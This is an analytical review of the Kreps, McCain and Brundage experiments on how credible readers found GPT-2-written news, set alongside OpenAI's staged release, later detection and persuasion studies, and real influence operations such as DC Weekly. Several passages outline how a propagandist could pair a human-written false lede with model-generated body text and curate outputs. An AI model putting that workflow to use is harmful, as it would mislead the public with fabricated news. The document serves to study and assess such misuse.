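# Kreps, McCain and Brundage on the credibility of AI-generated news

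## GPT-2 and the question put to the researchers

In 2019 Sarah Kreps, Miles McCain and Miles Brundage asked people to read news stories written by a computer program. Readers rated hand-picked stories from the program's larger versions about as credible as a real New York Times article, but the researchers found almost no effect on political opinions. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, their 2020 paper in the Journal of Experimental Political Science, reports the three experiments.

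The program was GPT-2, a language model, which is software that continues a given text word by word. Its maker, the San Francisco company OpenAI, announced it in February 2019 but declined at the time to publish the full version, partly for fear that people would use it to produce fake news.

### The model and its staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. The training text came from eight million web pages. According to OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, the company found these pages by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had rated well.

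GPT-2 writes by continuing a prompt, the opening text that the user supplies. The model computes how probable each possible next word is, and the software chooses one of the more likely words at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. One common setting limits each choice to the 40 most likely words, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the release. Because the choice is random, the same prompt produces a different story on every run. Kreps and her co-authors used the first one or two sentences of a real news article as their prompt and let GPT-2 write the rest.

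GPT-2 usually continues a prompt on the same subject and in the same style, so the opening of a news report leads to newspaper prose with quotations and named officials, but the training task does not reward truth. One story about North Korea cited the congressman Ted Lieu as chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 sometimes repeated itself, changed topic without warning or described fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common on the web, such as Brexit, and it did worse on technical subjects. Because the quality varied, it matters a good deal whether readers in an experiment see curated text, where a person has picked the best samples, or uncurated text, which has only been cleaned automatically.

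OpenAI said it withheld the full model because people could deliberately misuse it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or faked content on social media, and send spam and phishing messages. On 14 February it published only a small version and kept back the larger models, the training data and the training code. The company did not expect secrecy to last, since other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work, but it hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first and that the field would gain time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, objected that there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm OpenAI described. The February announcement contained sample texts and benchmark scores but no test of whether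 readers would believe what the model wrote.

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models in steps, smaller versions first, and studying the effects between steps. GPT-2 came in four sizes. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers inside it that are adjusted during training.

| Parameters | Figure in OpenAI's early posts | Public release |
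|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117 million | February 2019 |
| 355 million | 345 million | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 762 million | August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | November 2019 |

The two columns of figures describe the same models; OpenAI had miscounted at first, as it acknowledged in the notes to its published code, *gpt-2*. The full model came out on 5 November, and The Next Web reported the release under the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

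### Why it mattered whether readers believed the text

Propaganda on social media was still largely manual work in 2019. Adkins and Hibbard (2019) pointed out in *The Coming Automation of Propaganda* that the public used the word "bots" for foreign manipulation, but live humans were carrying it out.

The standard example is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg. From 2014 it directed an influence operation (an organised and usually concealed attempt to shape public opinion) at the United States. In February 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against the agency and people who had worked there, in *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. The agency allegedly employed hundreds of people, more than eighty of them on its American project by July 2016. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research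 Agency LLC* (2018), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, "specialists" ran false American accounts in day and night shifts and posted at hours that suited American time zones. By September 2016 the monthly budget of the wider operation, which also had Russian and other foreign audiences, exceeded 1.25 million dollars.

Those are prosecutors' allegations, but accounts from inside the agency also describe heavy manual labour. In 2013 it expected recruits to post about 100 times a day, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. A manager told one reporter at a job interview that the agency hired people because robots worked mechanically and search engines sometimes banned them. Bespalov, a former employee whose story appears in the Information Professionals Association's *A Mole Among Trolls*, had to rewrite 20 articles a day for fake Ukrainian news sites,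 changing the wording so that each looked original and leaned towards Russia. At that rate, one writer would need 15 working days to produce 300 articles, the number OpenAI generated with each of three model sizes for just one of the Kreps experiments.

So a model could in principle remove the limit that human writers put on such an operation, without the mechanical repetition that gave simpler programs away. Kreps and McCain described how this might work in an article for Foreign Affairs, reprinted in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. A person writes the lede, the opening sentences that carry the false claim, and GPT-2 writes the body. The details of the body hardly matter as long as it stays on topic and sounds trustworthy enough for readers to accept that the invented event took place. The scheme depends on perceived credibility, meaning how believable readers say a story is, because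 producing more articles doesn't help if readers dismiss them as nonsense.

Two things complicate the argument about cost. Kreps and McCain generated 20 continuations for their first test and kept the three most convincing, and they expected a real campaign using the same version of GPT-2 to filter its output in a similar way. Someone would then have to read six or seven stories for every one published. That is quicker than writing, but the labour would disappear only if the text were credible without curation. The agency also had expenses besides writing, for work that GPT-2 could not do. According to the indictment, it ran graphics, data analysis and finance departments, rented servers in the United States, used stolen identities and bought advertisements.

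### Credibility, detection, persuasion and use

People tend to conflate four questions about machine-written news that need separate answers: whether readers find it credible, whether they can tell that a machine wrote it, whether it changes their opinions, and whether anyone is using it to mislead.

A story's credibility is how believable readers judge it to be, whether or not it is true. Some readers distrust even the New York Times, so the researchers needed ratings of a genuine article for comparison.

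Detection means judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A detection experiment asks readers to make that judgement and counts the correct answers. Solaiman and colleagues describe one, by Ippolito and colleagues, in which online workers did about as well as chance, while university students who had first gone through examples as a group did much better. Readers can easily doubt a story's credibility without suspecting that a machine wrote it. In a report of October 2019, Kreps and McCain noted that a number of their respondents suspected "fake news", but none suggested the story lacked a human author. Those remarks answered an open question about credibility, not one about authorship, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure how well people detect machine text.

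In a short summary of their findings for political scientists, Kreps and colleagues wrote that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation". A reader may believe that a ship was seized without changing their opinion of sanctions. An influence operation may not need to change anyone's opinions. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, a Brookings commentary on the research, Kreps and McCain argued that the Internet Research Agency had tried to entrench existing attitudes rather than change them. The indictment gives the agency's stated goal as spreading distrust of the candidates and of the political system.

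No survey can establish how GPT-2 is used in practice, so that question falls to investigators. OpenAI watched public forums during the staged release and wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, in November 2019, that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weaker reassurance than it may sound, because Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups, the likeliest to have both the means and the motive, were hard to observe. They also knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

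The study measured perceived credibility in all three experiments. It also measured persuasion, by asking people about immigration policy after they had read a story on the subject. It did not measure use, and its evidence on detection is indirect. In the preprint's abstract, Kreps and colleagues described the first experiment as a study of "human detection". They changed this to "human perceptions" in the journal abstract, which fits the ratings better. Both abstracts conclude that people are largely incapable of distinguishing machine-written from human-written text, but credibility ratings alone cannot establish that.

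### The researchers and OpenAI

Kreps is a professor of government at Cornell University. McCain, who had founded an organisation called Politiwatch and campaigned for privacy and government transparency, was at Stanford University by the time the journal article appeared. Brundage worked at OpenAI and helped shape the policy under examination, co-writing both the February announcement and the May update that introduced staged release.

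Kreps and McCain ran their first test with a version of GPT-2 that anyone could download. They needed OpenAI's help to study the larger models before their release, and Cornell became one of four research partners. Cornell's task was to study how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied statistical detection.

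According to a note in the journal article, OpenAI gave early access to GPT-2 free of charge under a non-disclosure agreement, Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds, and Brundage was an OpenAI employee. Kreps and McCain declared no other relationship with interested parties. OpenAI also published the general terms of its partnership agreements. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. Individual agreements were negotiable, so the one with Cornell may have differed in detail.

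OpenAI supplied the model, generated the stories for at least one experiment and employed one of the three authors, while its own release decisions depended on the answer. None of this shows that the company shaped the results. The funding was separate, and the authors deposited their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, where other researchers can rerun the analysis.

### From magazine article to journal

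The findings also came out in stages. The 2019 Foreign Affairs article, by Kreps and McCain alone, reported a survey of 500 people who read either a New York Times report on the seizure of a North Korean ship or one of three GPT-2 continuations of its opening. A majority found each version credible. OpenAI cited the result in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* in August 2019, published alongside the first version of its report on the release. The updated report of November 2019 lists Kreps and McCain among its authors and includes as an appendix their October paper comparing three sizes of GPT-2.

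The three-author preprint followed in February 2020. The authors revised it that September, and the journal put the article online on 20 November 2020, a year after OpenAI had released the last and largest model. OpenAI had therefore made its decisions with only the early results. The print edition is dated spring 2022. The journal version also reorders the experiments, moving the comparison of model sizes from second to third and the study of partisanship and immigration up to second.

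## How credible readers found the generated stories

The first experiment began with the survey about the Wise Honest, the seized North Korean ship, and extended it to larger versions of GPT-2. Each reader rated either the genuine New York Times article or a generated story with the same opening. The article, from May 2019, reported that North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations had protested the ship's seizure.

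The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They answered a few questions about foreign policy, read one story, and rated it very credible, somewhat credible, not very credible or not at all credible. The share who "found a story credible" appears to combine the first two answers.

The researchers picked the best three or four of about 20 stories from each of three model sizes (355M, 774M and 1.5B parameters). According to the study's methodological *Appendix* (2020), they judged the stories on grammar, on whether real people had their correct titles, and on whether the text stayed on topic. One rejected story switched from Kim Jong Un to instructions for a green Easter cake.

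Each model size had its own wave of readers in the summer of 2019. In the 355M wave, about 125 people read each of three generated stories and another 125 read the Times article. Their ratings were high, so the researchers made the test harder for the larger models by giving each one only the article's first sentence for two of its four stories. About 100 people read each of these stories.

### The 355M stories

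According to the Foreign Affairs article reprinted in Majalla, 83% of readers in the 355M wave found the Times report credible. For the three generated stories, the figure ranged from 58% to 72%.

Readers did notice a difference in quality. With groups of 125, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points. The worst story was clearly less credible than the Times, and the gap between the best story and the Times was just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But a majority still found each story credible, even though the stories were not good. In one, an ambassador refers to "legitimate game-show celebrations in which preparations for a nuclear test takes place". In another, the congressman Ted Lieu chairs an imaginary trade committee. The third says that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

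The researchers gave the committee and the initials as examples of errors they had filtered out, but both appear in the stories that the *Appendix* reproduces as the ones readers saw. The curation was therefore looser than described. This makes the ratings more striking, but it also raises the question of how closely people read. The questionnaire's attention check, which told people to choose "I don't know" whatever the question asked, catches someone who clicks through without reading the questions, but not someone who skims the story. No question tested whether readers had taken in what the story said.

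People's willingness to share a story also had little to do with its credibility. About a quarter of those who read the Times article said they would share it on social media, and the proportion for the least credible generated story was not significantly different.

### Near-parity with the Times

Readers found the larger models' stories more credible. Solaiman and colleagues report average credibility of about 66% for the 355M stories and around 75% for the 774M and 1.5B stories, which was statistically similar to the Times article. One of the 774M stories scored higher than the real article.

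It is unclear which Times rating they had in mind, since 75% is well below the 83% of the first wave. Either a new group of readers rated the article less favourably or the 75% describes only the generated stories. For the later waves, the text of the *Appendix* describes four generated stories with 100 readers each and no Times group. But its table of participants lists 507 people for the 774M wave and 504 for the 1.5B wave, about 100 more than four such stories need. Most likely, a new group read the Times article in each wave. This is uncertain because the text and the table also disagree about the dates of all three waves.

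How close the generated stories came to the Times depends on which figure is the right comparison. If it is the original 83%, the larger models' stories were about eight points behind, but a test of any one of them against the Times would still have found no significant difference.

Groups of about 100 readers are too small to detect moderate differences in credibility reliably. If 100 people read each of two stories and about 75% find each credible, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about six points. The usual test then treats any gap below about 12 points as possible chance. It would miss a true gap of 12 points about half the time, and the gap would have to be about 17 points for the test to detect it four times out of five. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore rules out a large deficit in the generated stories, but not a moderate one. To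 show that the stories were equally credible, the researchers would have needed many more readers and a margin, set in advance, within which two ratings would count as equal.

The comparison between model sizes is even less reliable. It uses only three or four selected stories per model, and the three 355M stories differed from one another by 14 points, more than the average gain of about nine points from 355M to the larger models. The choice of stories could therefore account for a good part of that gain. The waves also surveyed different people at different times, so readers were not randomly assigned to a model size.

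### A real event and a human opening

Every generated story opened with the Times's own words. The longer prompt is about 90 words long and has three sentences, though the researchers called it two. It makes up nearly a third of the shortest story from the 355M model. No group read the opening alone or the opening followed by a clumsy human continuation, so the experiment cannot separate the credibility due to GPT-2's text from the credibility due to the Times's opening.

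The opening was also true. American officials had seized the ship, and some readers may have remembered it, but the campaign that Kreps and McCain imagined would start from a false opening. The experiment tested only whether adding machine-written detail to a believable opening makes the story unbelievable, and found that it often doesn't. It did not test whether readers would believe an invented seizure.

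All the stories in this experiment came from one article about North Korea, a country where few Americans could name the ambassador or check a quotation. A report on a local school or a football match would give readers more chances to catch mistakes. The study's second experiment used three articles on immigration, but the study compared model sizes only with the North Korea article.

The sample also differed from the American public. About 55% of participants had a college degree, compared with roughly a third of the population, and half or more were Democrats. Kreps and McCain argued in their October 2019 paper that educated readers should be better at spotting errors, so the general public might find the stories even more credible. That is plausible, but people paid by the task also have a reason to read quickly, which would raise their ratings of a flawed story.

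### Stories that nobody had selected

In the third experiment, people no longer selected the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories per model from the first sentence of the same Times article, and a short program called StoryCleaner tidied the text without discarding any story, however bad. The program deleted short lines mentioning advertisements and any line inviting the reader to subscribe or sign up, cut off stories where the model had marked the end, and removed a last line if it broke off in mid-sentence.

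About 200 people per model took part, and each read a different story. This design is better for judging a model than using three or four hand-picked stories, because the average rating reflects the model's ordinary output.

The researchers also used a finer measure, a credibility index that runs from 1 to 10. Readers rated how believable and how accurate the story was and how clearly it explained the event, each from 1 to 4. The index is the sum of these three ratings minus two. It does not include a separate question about political bias.

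The means in the table below come from the journal article by Kreps and colleagues. The intervals are calculated from other figures in the *Appendix*, which lists the average covariance between the three ratings and their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to several questions move together. For three questions, the variance of the total is nine times the covariance divided by alpha. For the 355M model that is 9 × 0.3656 / 0.8005, or about 4.1, so individual scores typically fell about two points from the mean.

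| Model | Readers | Mean credibility index | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 203 | 6.65 | 6.4 to 6.9 |
| 774M | 199 | 6.72 | 6.5 to 7.0 |
| 1.5B | 207 | 6.93 | 6.7 to 7.2 |

A mean between 6.6 and 7.0 corresponds to an average answer of about 2.9 or 3 on the original scales, where 3 means "somewhat" believable, accurate or clear. This is a high score for unselected output from a 2019 model, but it is hard to judge how high because nobody in this experiment read the Times article. The claim that GPT-2 matched a real newspaper therefore applies only to the curated stories.

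The three means are also too close together to rank the models. With groups of this size, two means would have to differ by nearly 0.4 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and the largest difference, between the 355M and 1.5B models, is 0.28.

Kreps and McCain thought the 1.5B model's advantage came from its best stories. Nineteen of its readers gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. A difference of five people in 200 could easily be due to chance. Each story also had only one reader, so a perfect score may come from a generous reader as easily as from a good story.

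The written comments are more informative. The researchers asked people what they had in mind when they called a story credible or not. Some had read carefully, including one who complained that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others relied on their impression of the story ("It seemed very well researched") or on what they already thought of the president ("Sounds like something Trump would let happen"). One had heard about the missile launches but wasn't sure the ambassador's name was right.

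Solaiman and colleagues reported that many participants explained away inaccuracies, noticing an error or a lack of sources but still rating the story by its plausibility. Ratings of accuracy varied more between model sizes than ratings of believability or clarity did. If readers care most about whether a story fits what they expect, making fewer factual mistakes adds little to a model's credibility. That would explain the small differences in the table, though it is a less comfortable explanation than the models being equally good.

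### Two results that do not fit together

The published means suggest that readers found the 355M model's stories barely less credible than the other models' stories, but a second analysis of the same experiment points to a very large difference.

The researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the models' whole distributions of scores. For every possible score, the test calculates the share of readers who gave that score or a lower one, then finds where two models' shares differ most. According to the *Appendix*, the share for 355M exceeded the share for 774M by at most 60.9 percentage points. The largest gap in the opposite direction was 5.5 points.

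These two numbers set a minimum difference between the means. On a ten-step scale, the difference between two means equals the sum of the gaps at the nine steps below the top. One of those gaps is 0.609 in favour of the 774M model. The other eight can each favour the 355M model by at most 0.055, so the means must differ by at least 0.609 − 8 × 0.055, or about 0.17. The published means differ by only 0.07.

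The two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same ten-step index. The researchers did not name the variable they tested, so it may have been something else. An earlier mean of 6.07 for the 355M model, which they reported in 2019, would also satisfy the limit. Neither fact settles where the mismatch arose, but the mismatch affects what a reader can conclude from the experiment, because the 355M model is clearly inferior according to the test but not according to the means. The two analyses agree about the larger models. The biggest gap between 774M and 1.5B in either direction was 0.051, which could easily be due to chance.

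### Authorship, and the models that followed

None of the three questionnaires included a question about who or what had written the story, so they offer little support for the claim by Kreps and colleagues that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" machine-written from human-written text. For the 355M model, the ratings are evidence against the claim, since readers found its stories less credible than the Times story although no one had suggested that a machine might have written them.

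Studies that did ask about authorship found that people could often recognise GPT-2's text. Trained raters in an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues correctly identified the source of text from the 774M model in up to 71% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Clark and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that accuracy for the 1.5B model reached 62% at best. Many readers were therefore fooled, but calling readers "largely incapable" of telling the difference is an overstatement, at least for people who know to look for machine-written text.

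Solaiman and colleagues credited the Cornell team with showing "diminishing returns" from larger models, meaning that each increase in size improves the text less than the one before. The 2019 scores fit that pattern, with a large increase from 355M to 774M and a small one from 774M to 1.5B. The published means don't fit it, because the first difference is 0.07 and the second is 0.21, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

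Even a clear pattern would have covered only two increases in model size, each roughly a doubling. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Writing for Brookings that year, Kreps and McCain called it "orders of magnitude more powerful" and expected the challenge to democratic discourse to grow.

GPT-3 made detection much harder. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), people told its news articles from human ones with about 52% accuracy. Clark and colleagues, who tested both GPT-2 and GPT-3, also found that participants did no better than chance on GPT-3, and training the participants raised accuracy only to about 55%. GPT-3 had more and different training data as well as more parameters, so the change can't be attributed to size alone. Still, it showed within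 a year that the small gap between the 774M and 1.5B models did not mean machine text was close to its limit.

Credibility ratings were a poor basis for that forecast. Once a few hand-picked stories score about as well as a real article, the ratings have little room to show improvement. A better model can still produce good stories more reliably, keep them coherent for longer and save its user from having to pick out the best ones.

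Some readers could still detect generated text reliably after language models improved. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to label 300 English non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. Participants who seldom used tools like ChatGPT did about as well as chance. The majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was right on all but one article, even though the models were far more capable than GPT-3 and some of the texts had been altered to avoid detection.

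These frequent users had learned to recognise patterns of vocabulary and structure in machine-written text, which almost nobody outside a laboratory had the chance to do in 2019. They also knew that a machine had written some of the articles and were looking for signs of it, whereas the readers of the Wise Honest stories had not been warned. It is uncertain how well the frequent users would do on the models of late 2026, because newer systems have replaced the ones they were tested on.

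## Whether credible stories changed readers' opinions

In their second experiment, Kreps and colleagues measured both credibility and persuasion. In September 2019, 1,506 people gave their party and ideology, read one news story about migrants heading for the United States, and then answered questions about immigration and the story. The researchers wanted to know whether people more readily believe a story whose slant matches their own party's, and whether they still believe it after a warning.

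The researchers used three real reports about the migrant "caravans" of 2018 and 2019 and did not tell readers which outlet had published them. HuffPost, on the left, described LGBTQ migrants who had reached Tijuana before the main group. The Associated Press (AP), in the centre, described new arrivals and the American troops waiting across the border. Fox News, on the right, reported on government files about migrants with criminal records. The 1.5B model continued the first sentence of each report. Two people ranked 20 outputs by much the same criteria as in the first experiment, and the researchers used the best.

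Each reader saw one of nine texts, chosen at random: three originals, a generated version of each, and each generated version with a disclaimer above it. According to the disclaimer, the article might be false or misleading, might be meant to stir up anger, and might contain doctored images, false attributions and AI-generated content.

Even the best outputs had obvious mistakes. The generated HuffPost story puts the city of Tapachula in the wrong Mexican state and has Eric Holder speaking as attorney general, a post he had left three years earlier. The generated Fox story mentions law enforcement "inside NASA". Some outlet names also reappeared. Unlike the original, the generated AP story has the agency's initials in its first line, and the generated Fox story twice cites Breitbart, a right-wing site. These names gave readers hints about the source that the originals did not.

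### Ratings by party, and the disclaimer

On a scale from 1 to 4, Democrats rated the original HuffPost story 3.19 and its generated version 2.86, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Generated text nearly matched the Times story in the first experiment, but it did not do so for every story, even when it was hand-picked from the largest model's output. The generated HuffPost version is less than half as long as the original and lacks its explanation of asylum law, which may account for part of the gap.

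Republicans rated the same generated story 3.00, slightly higher than Democrats did. If people simply believed what suited their party, Democrats should have rated it higher. GPT-2's version may have lost the slant, since it has more about smugglers, forged documents and tougher border security than about how the migrants were treated. Across all the stories, Democrats were somewhat more sceptical than Republicans.

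The disclaimer lowered the generated HuffPost story's rating from 2.86 to 2.51 among Democrats and from 3.00 to 2.53 among Republicans. It did not significantly change either party's rating of the Fox story. Party loyalty could explain why Republicans kept believing a story that suited their politics, but not why Democrats' ratings also stayed about the same. If participants were split evenly, each text had about 78 Democrats and 47 Republicans, too few to detect a modest change reliably.

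The researchers put no disclaimer on the original stories, because they were testing whether a warning would weaken belief in generated text. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the disclaimer would have lowered trust in the genuine HuffPost report just as much. That comparison matters most to anyone considering such warnings, since a disclaimer is useful if it lowers trust in false stories more than in true ones. The experiment also cannot show which part of the disclaimer worked, because the mention of AI came last in a list of more alarming possibilities.

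Later experiments filled both gaps. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain a mix of true and false headlines, half of them written by ChatGPT. In one condition, they labeled some human-written headlines as AI-generated. The label reduced the credibility of these headlines about as much as that of AI-written ones, and it affected true and false headlines about equally. Labeling a headline "false" reduced its credibility far more.

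In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi found that the label made readers sceptical because they assumed AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. When the researchers told them that AI had only polished a journalist's text, the label no longer had this effect.

Two other trials measured policy opinions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a line attributing it to ChatGPT. These readers thought the article less accurate and were less interested in the policy than the other half, but they supported the policy just as much.

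Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. The arguments moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and labeling them as AI-generated did not significantly change that effect. The label didn't significantly lower ratings of their accuracy either, perhaps because it credited the text to an "expert AI model".

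The table below shows each fall in credibility or accuracy as a share of the scale's full range, to allow a rough comparison of the studies.

| Study | Warning | Fall in rating | Effect on policy opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and colleagues, HuffPost version | Possibly false, misleading or AI-generated | 12% (Democrats), 16% (Republicans) | None found |
| Kreps and colleagues, Fox version | Same | Not significant | None found |
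| Altay and Gilardi | "False" | 12% | Not measured |
| Altay and Gilardi | AI-generated | 4% | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Generated by ChatGPT | 4% | None found |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Written by an "expert AI model" | Not significant | None found |

On the HuffPost story, the 2019 disclaimer had about the same effect as a "false" label and about three times the effect of a plain AI label, so most of its effect probably came from the warning about falsehood. A platform that wants people to disbelieve a fabricated story should therefore label it as false, as Altay and Gilardi also recommend, though someone has to check the story first.

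### What "no change" meant

After reading, people said whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay the same, and whether they favoured expanding the wall on the Mexican border. Republicans strongly supported the wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever text they had read. Views on immigration levels did not change either.

This result does not establish whether reading a story changed opinions. The researchers did not ask about immigration beforehand, and every participant read a story about the caravan. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the nine groups with one another, but none of them shows what people would have thought if they had read nothing. If the original and generated versions had shifted opinions equally, the experiment would have found no difference between them.

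A later study shows how much an experiment can miss without a control group. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write new ones on the same topics. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Without the first group, the study would have shown the four-point gap between human and machine but not the 19-point effect of GPT-3's articles.

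The two studies measured different kinds of opinion, however. One claim in the propaganda was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall. A reader can come to believe that without changing their mind about whether to build the wall. People often accept a new fact more easily than they revise a political position, so the 19 points do not contradict the lack of change on immigration.

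Goldstein and colleagues also found that only 38.7% of readers considered the original propaganda trustworthy, even though it nearly doubled agreement with its claims. The caravan stories were fairly credible but had no measurable effect on readers' opinions, so a text's credibility doesn't reliably indicate whether it will persuade.

The 2019 experiment was also too small to detect modest effects. Even with the three stories pooled, it could reliably detect a difference between two versions among Democrats only if their readers' average answers to the five-step question on immigration levels were about a quarter of a step apart, or six or seven points out of 100. Among Republicans, the difference had to be more than eight points. These figures assume that answers typically fell one step from their mean. Later experiments found that a single AI-written message moved opinions by about six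 to ten points compared with no message, and the difference between two versions of a message would normally be smaller.

### Why opinions might have stayed where they were

One explanation is that Americans' views on immigration were too entrenched for any article to shift. Party differences on the wall were wide. But in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) shifted opinions on whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge residents. A conversation with a chatbot arguing in favour raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with an unrelated video. A human advocate's video of a minute or less raised it by about 14.

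College fees are a narrower question than how many immigrants to admit, and fewer people will have a settled answer. Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies because weak opinions are easier to change. Entrenched opinions therefore probably explain some of the 2019 result, especially on the wall, but views on immigration in general can change.

A simpler possibility is that the stories did not argue for anything. They were news reports, or imitations of them, and GPT-2 often wandered off the subject. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested 720 short messages from 24 language models on 25,982 Americans, some of whom read no message. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points. The best predictor of a model's success was whether its text was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for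 the assigned side. Models that often failed at this did not persuade people.

In the same experiment, persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or about three points for each tenfold increase in size. Extending that trend down to GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters gives a rough estimate of less than two points. Even that may be too high, because the models in the experiment had been trained to follow instructions and GPT-2 had not. An experiment with 1,506 people would not have detected an effect that small.

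Perhaps one story was too little to change readers' opinions, though Goldstein and colleagues got a large effect from a single article. Real campaigns repeat their messages. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied repetition with 1,200 people in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They had ChatGPT reword messages that two American disinformation campaigns had posted repeatedly, one about a stolen election and one about the COVID-19 pandemic. People who saw a series of the reworded posts did not believe the claims significantly more than a control group did. They did think the claims were more widely believed, an effect that was not clear among people who saw identical copies.

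That finding bears on a third explanation, which is that a campaign may want to create distrust, as the Internet Research Agency did, confuse people, or make a fringe view look common. Kreps and colleagues did not ask about confusion or distrust, so their finding of no change in opinions on immigration is not evidence that generated news is harmless in those ways.

### From articles to conversations

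Unlike GPT-2, newer models can answer a reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. The figures imply the written messages alone shifted opinions by about seven points. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

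The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Training and prompting a model to persuade made it more persuasive but less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A model's size mattered less than how developers trained it after its initial training. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, while a tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points.

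By 2026, AI models had become more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

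These results make the 2019 finding a poor guide to what current systems can do. They don't show that a propagandist would get the same effect, because the researchers paid people to take part and pay attention, while someone running a covert campaign first has to find people willing to listen.

### What influence operations have done with generated text

The best-documented case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from other sites, mainly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the outlet's name. On 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. They carelessly published some of the model's notes along with the text, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

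For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected nearly all of the site's articles and compared the two periods. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of subjects. They then showed each of 880 Americans one of 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive than the copied ones, but the difference was not significant, and both kinds clearly raised agreement with the article's main point.

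The comparison shows that a real operation used AI-generated news without losing credibility, which is close to what Kreps and McCain predicted. It cannot prove that AI caused the rise in output, because the operators may have changed other things at the same time.

The rewritten articles seem to have served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper, rather than to fill out a false opening as Kreps, McCain and Brundage had imagined. The operation used that cover to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media accounts, including those of members of Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten articles only had to be believable at a glance to provide this cover, so perceived credibility can matter even when persuasion is close to zero.

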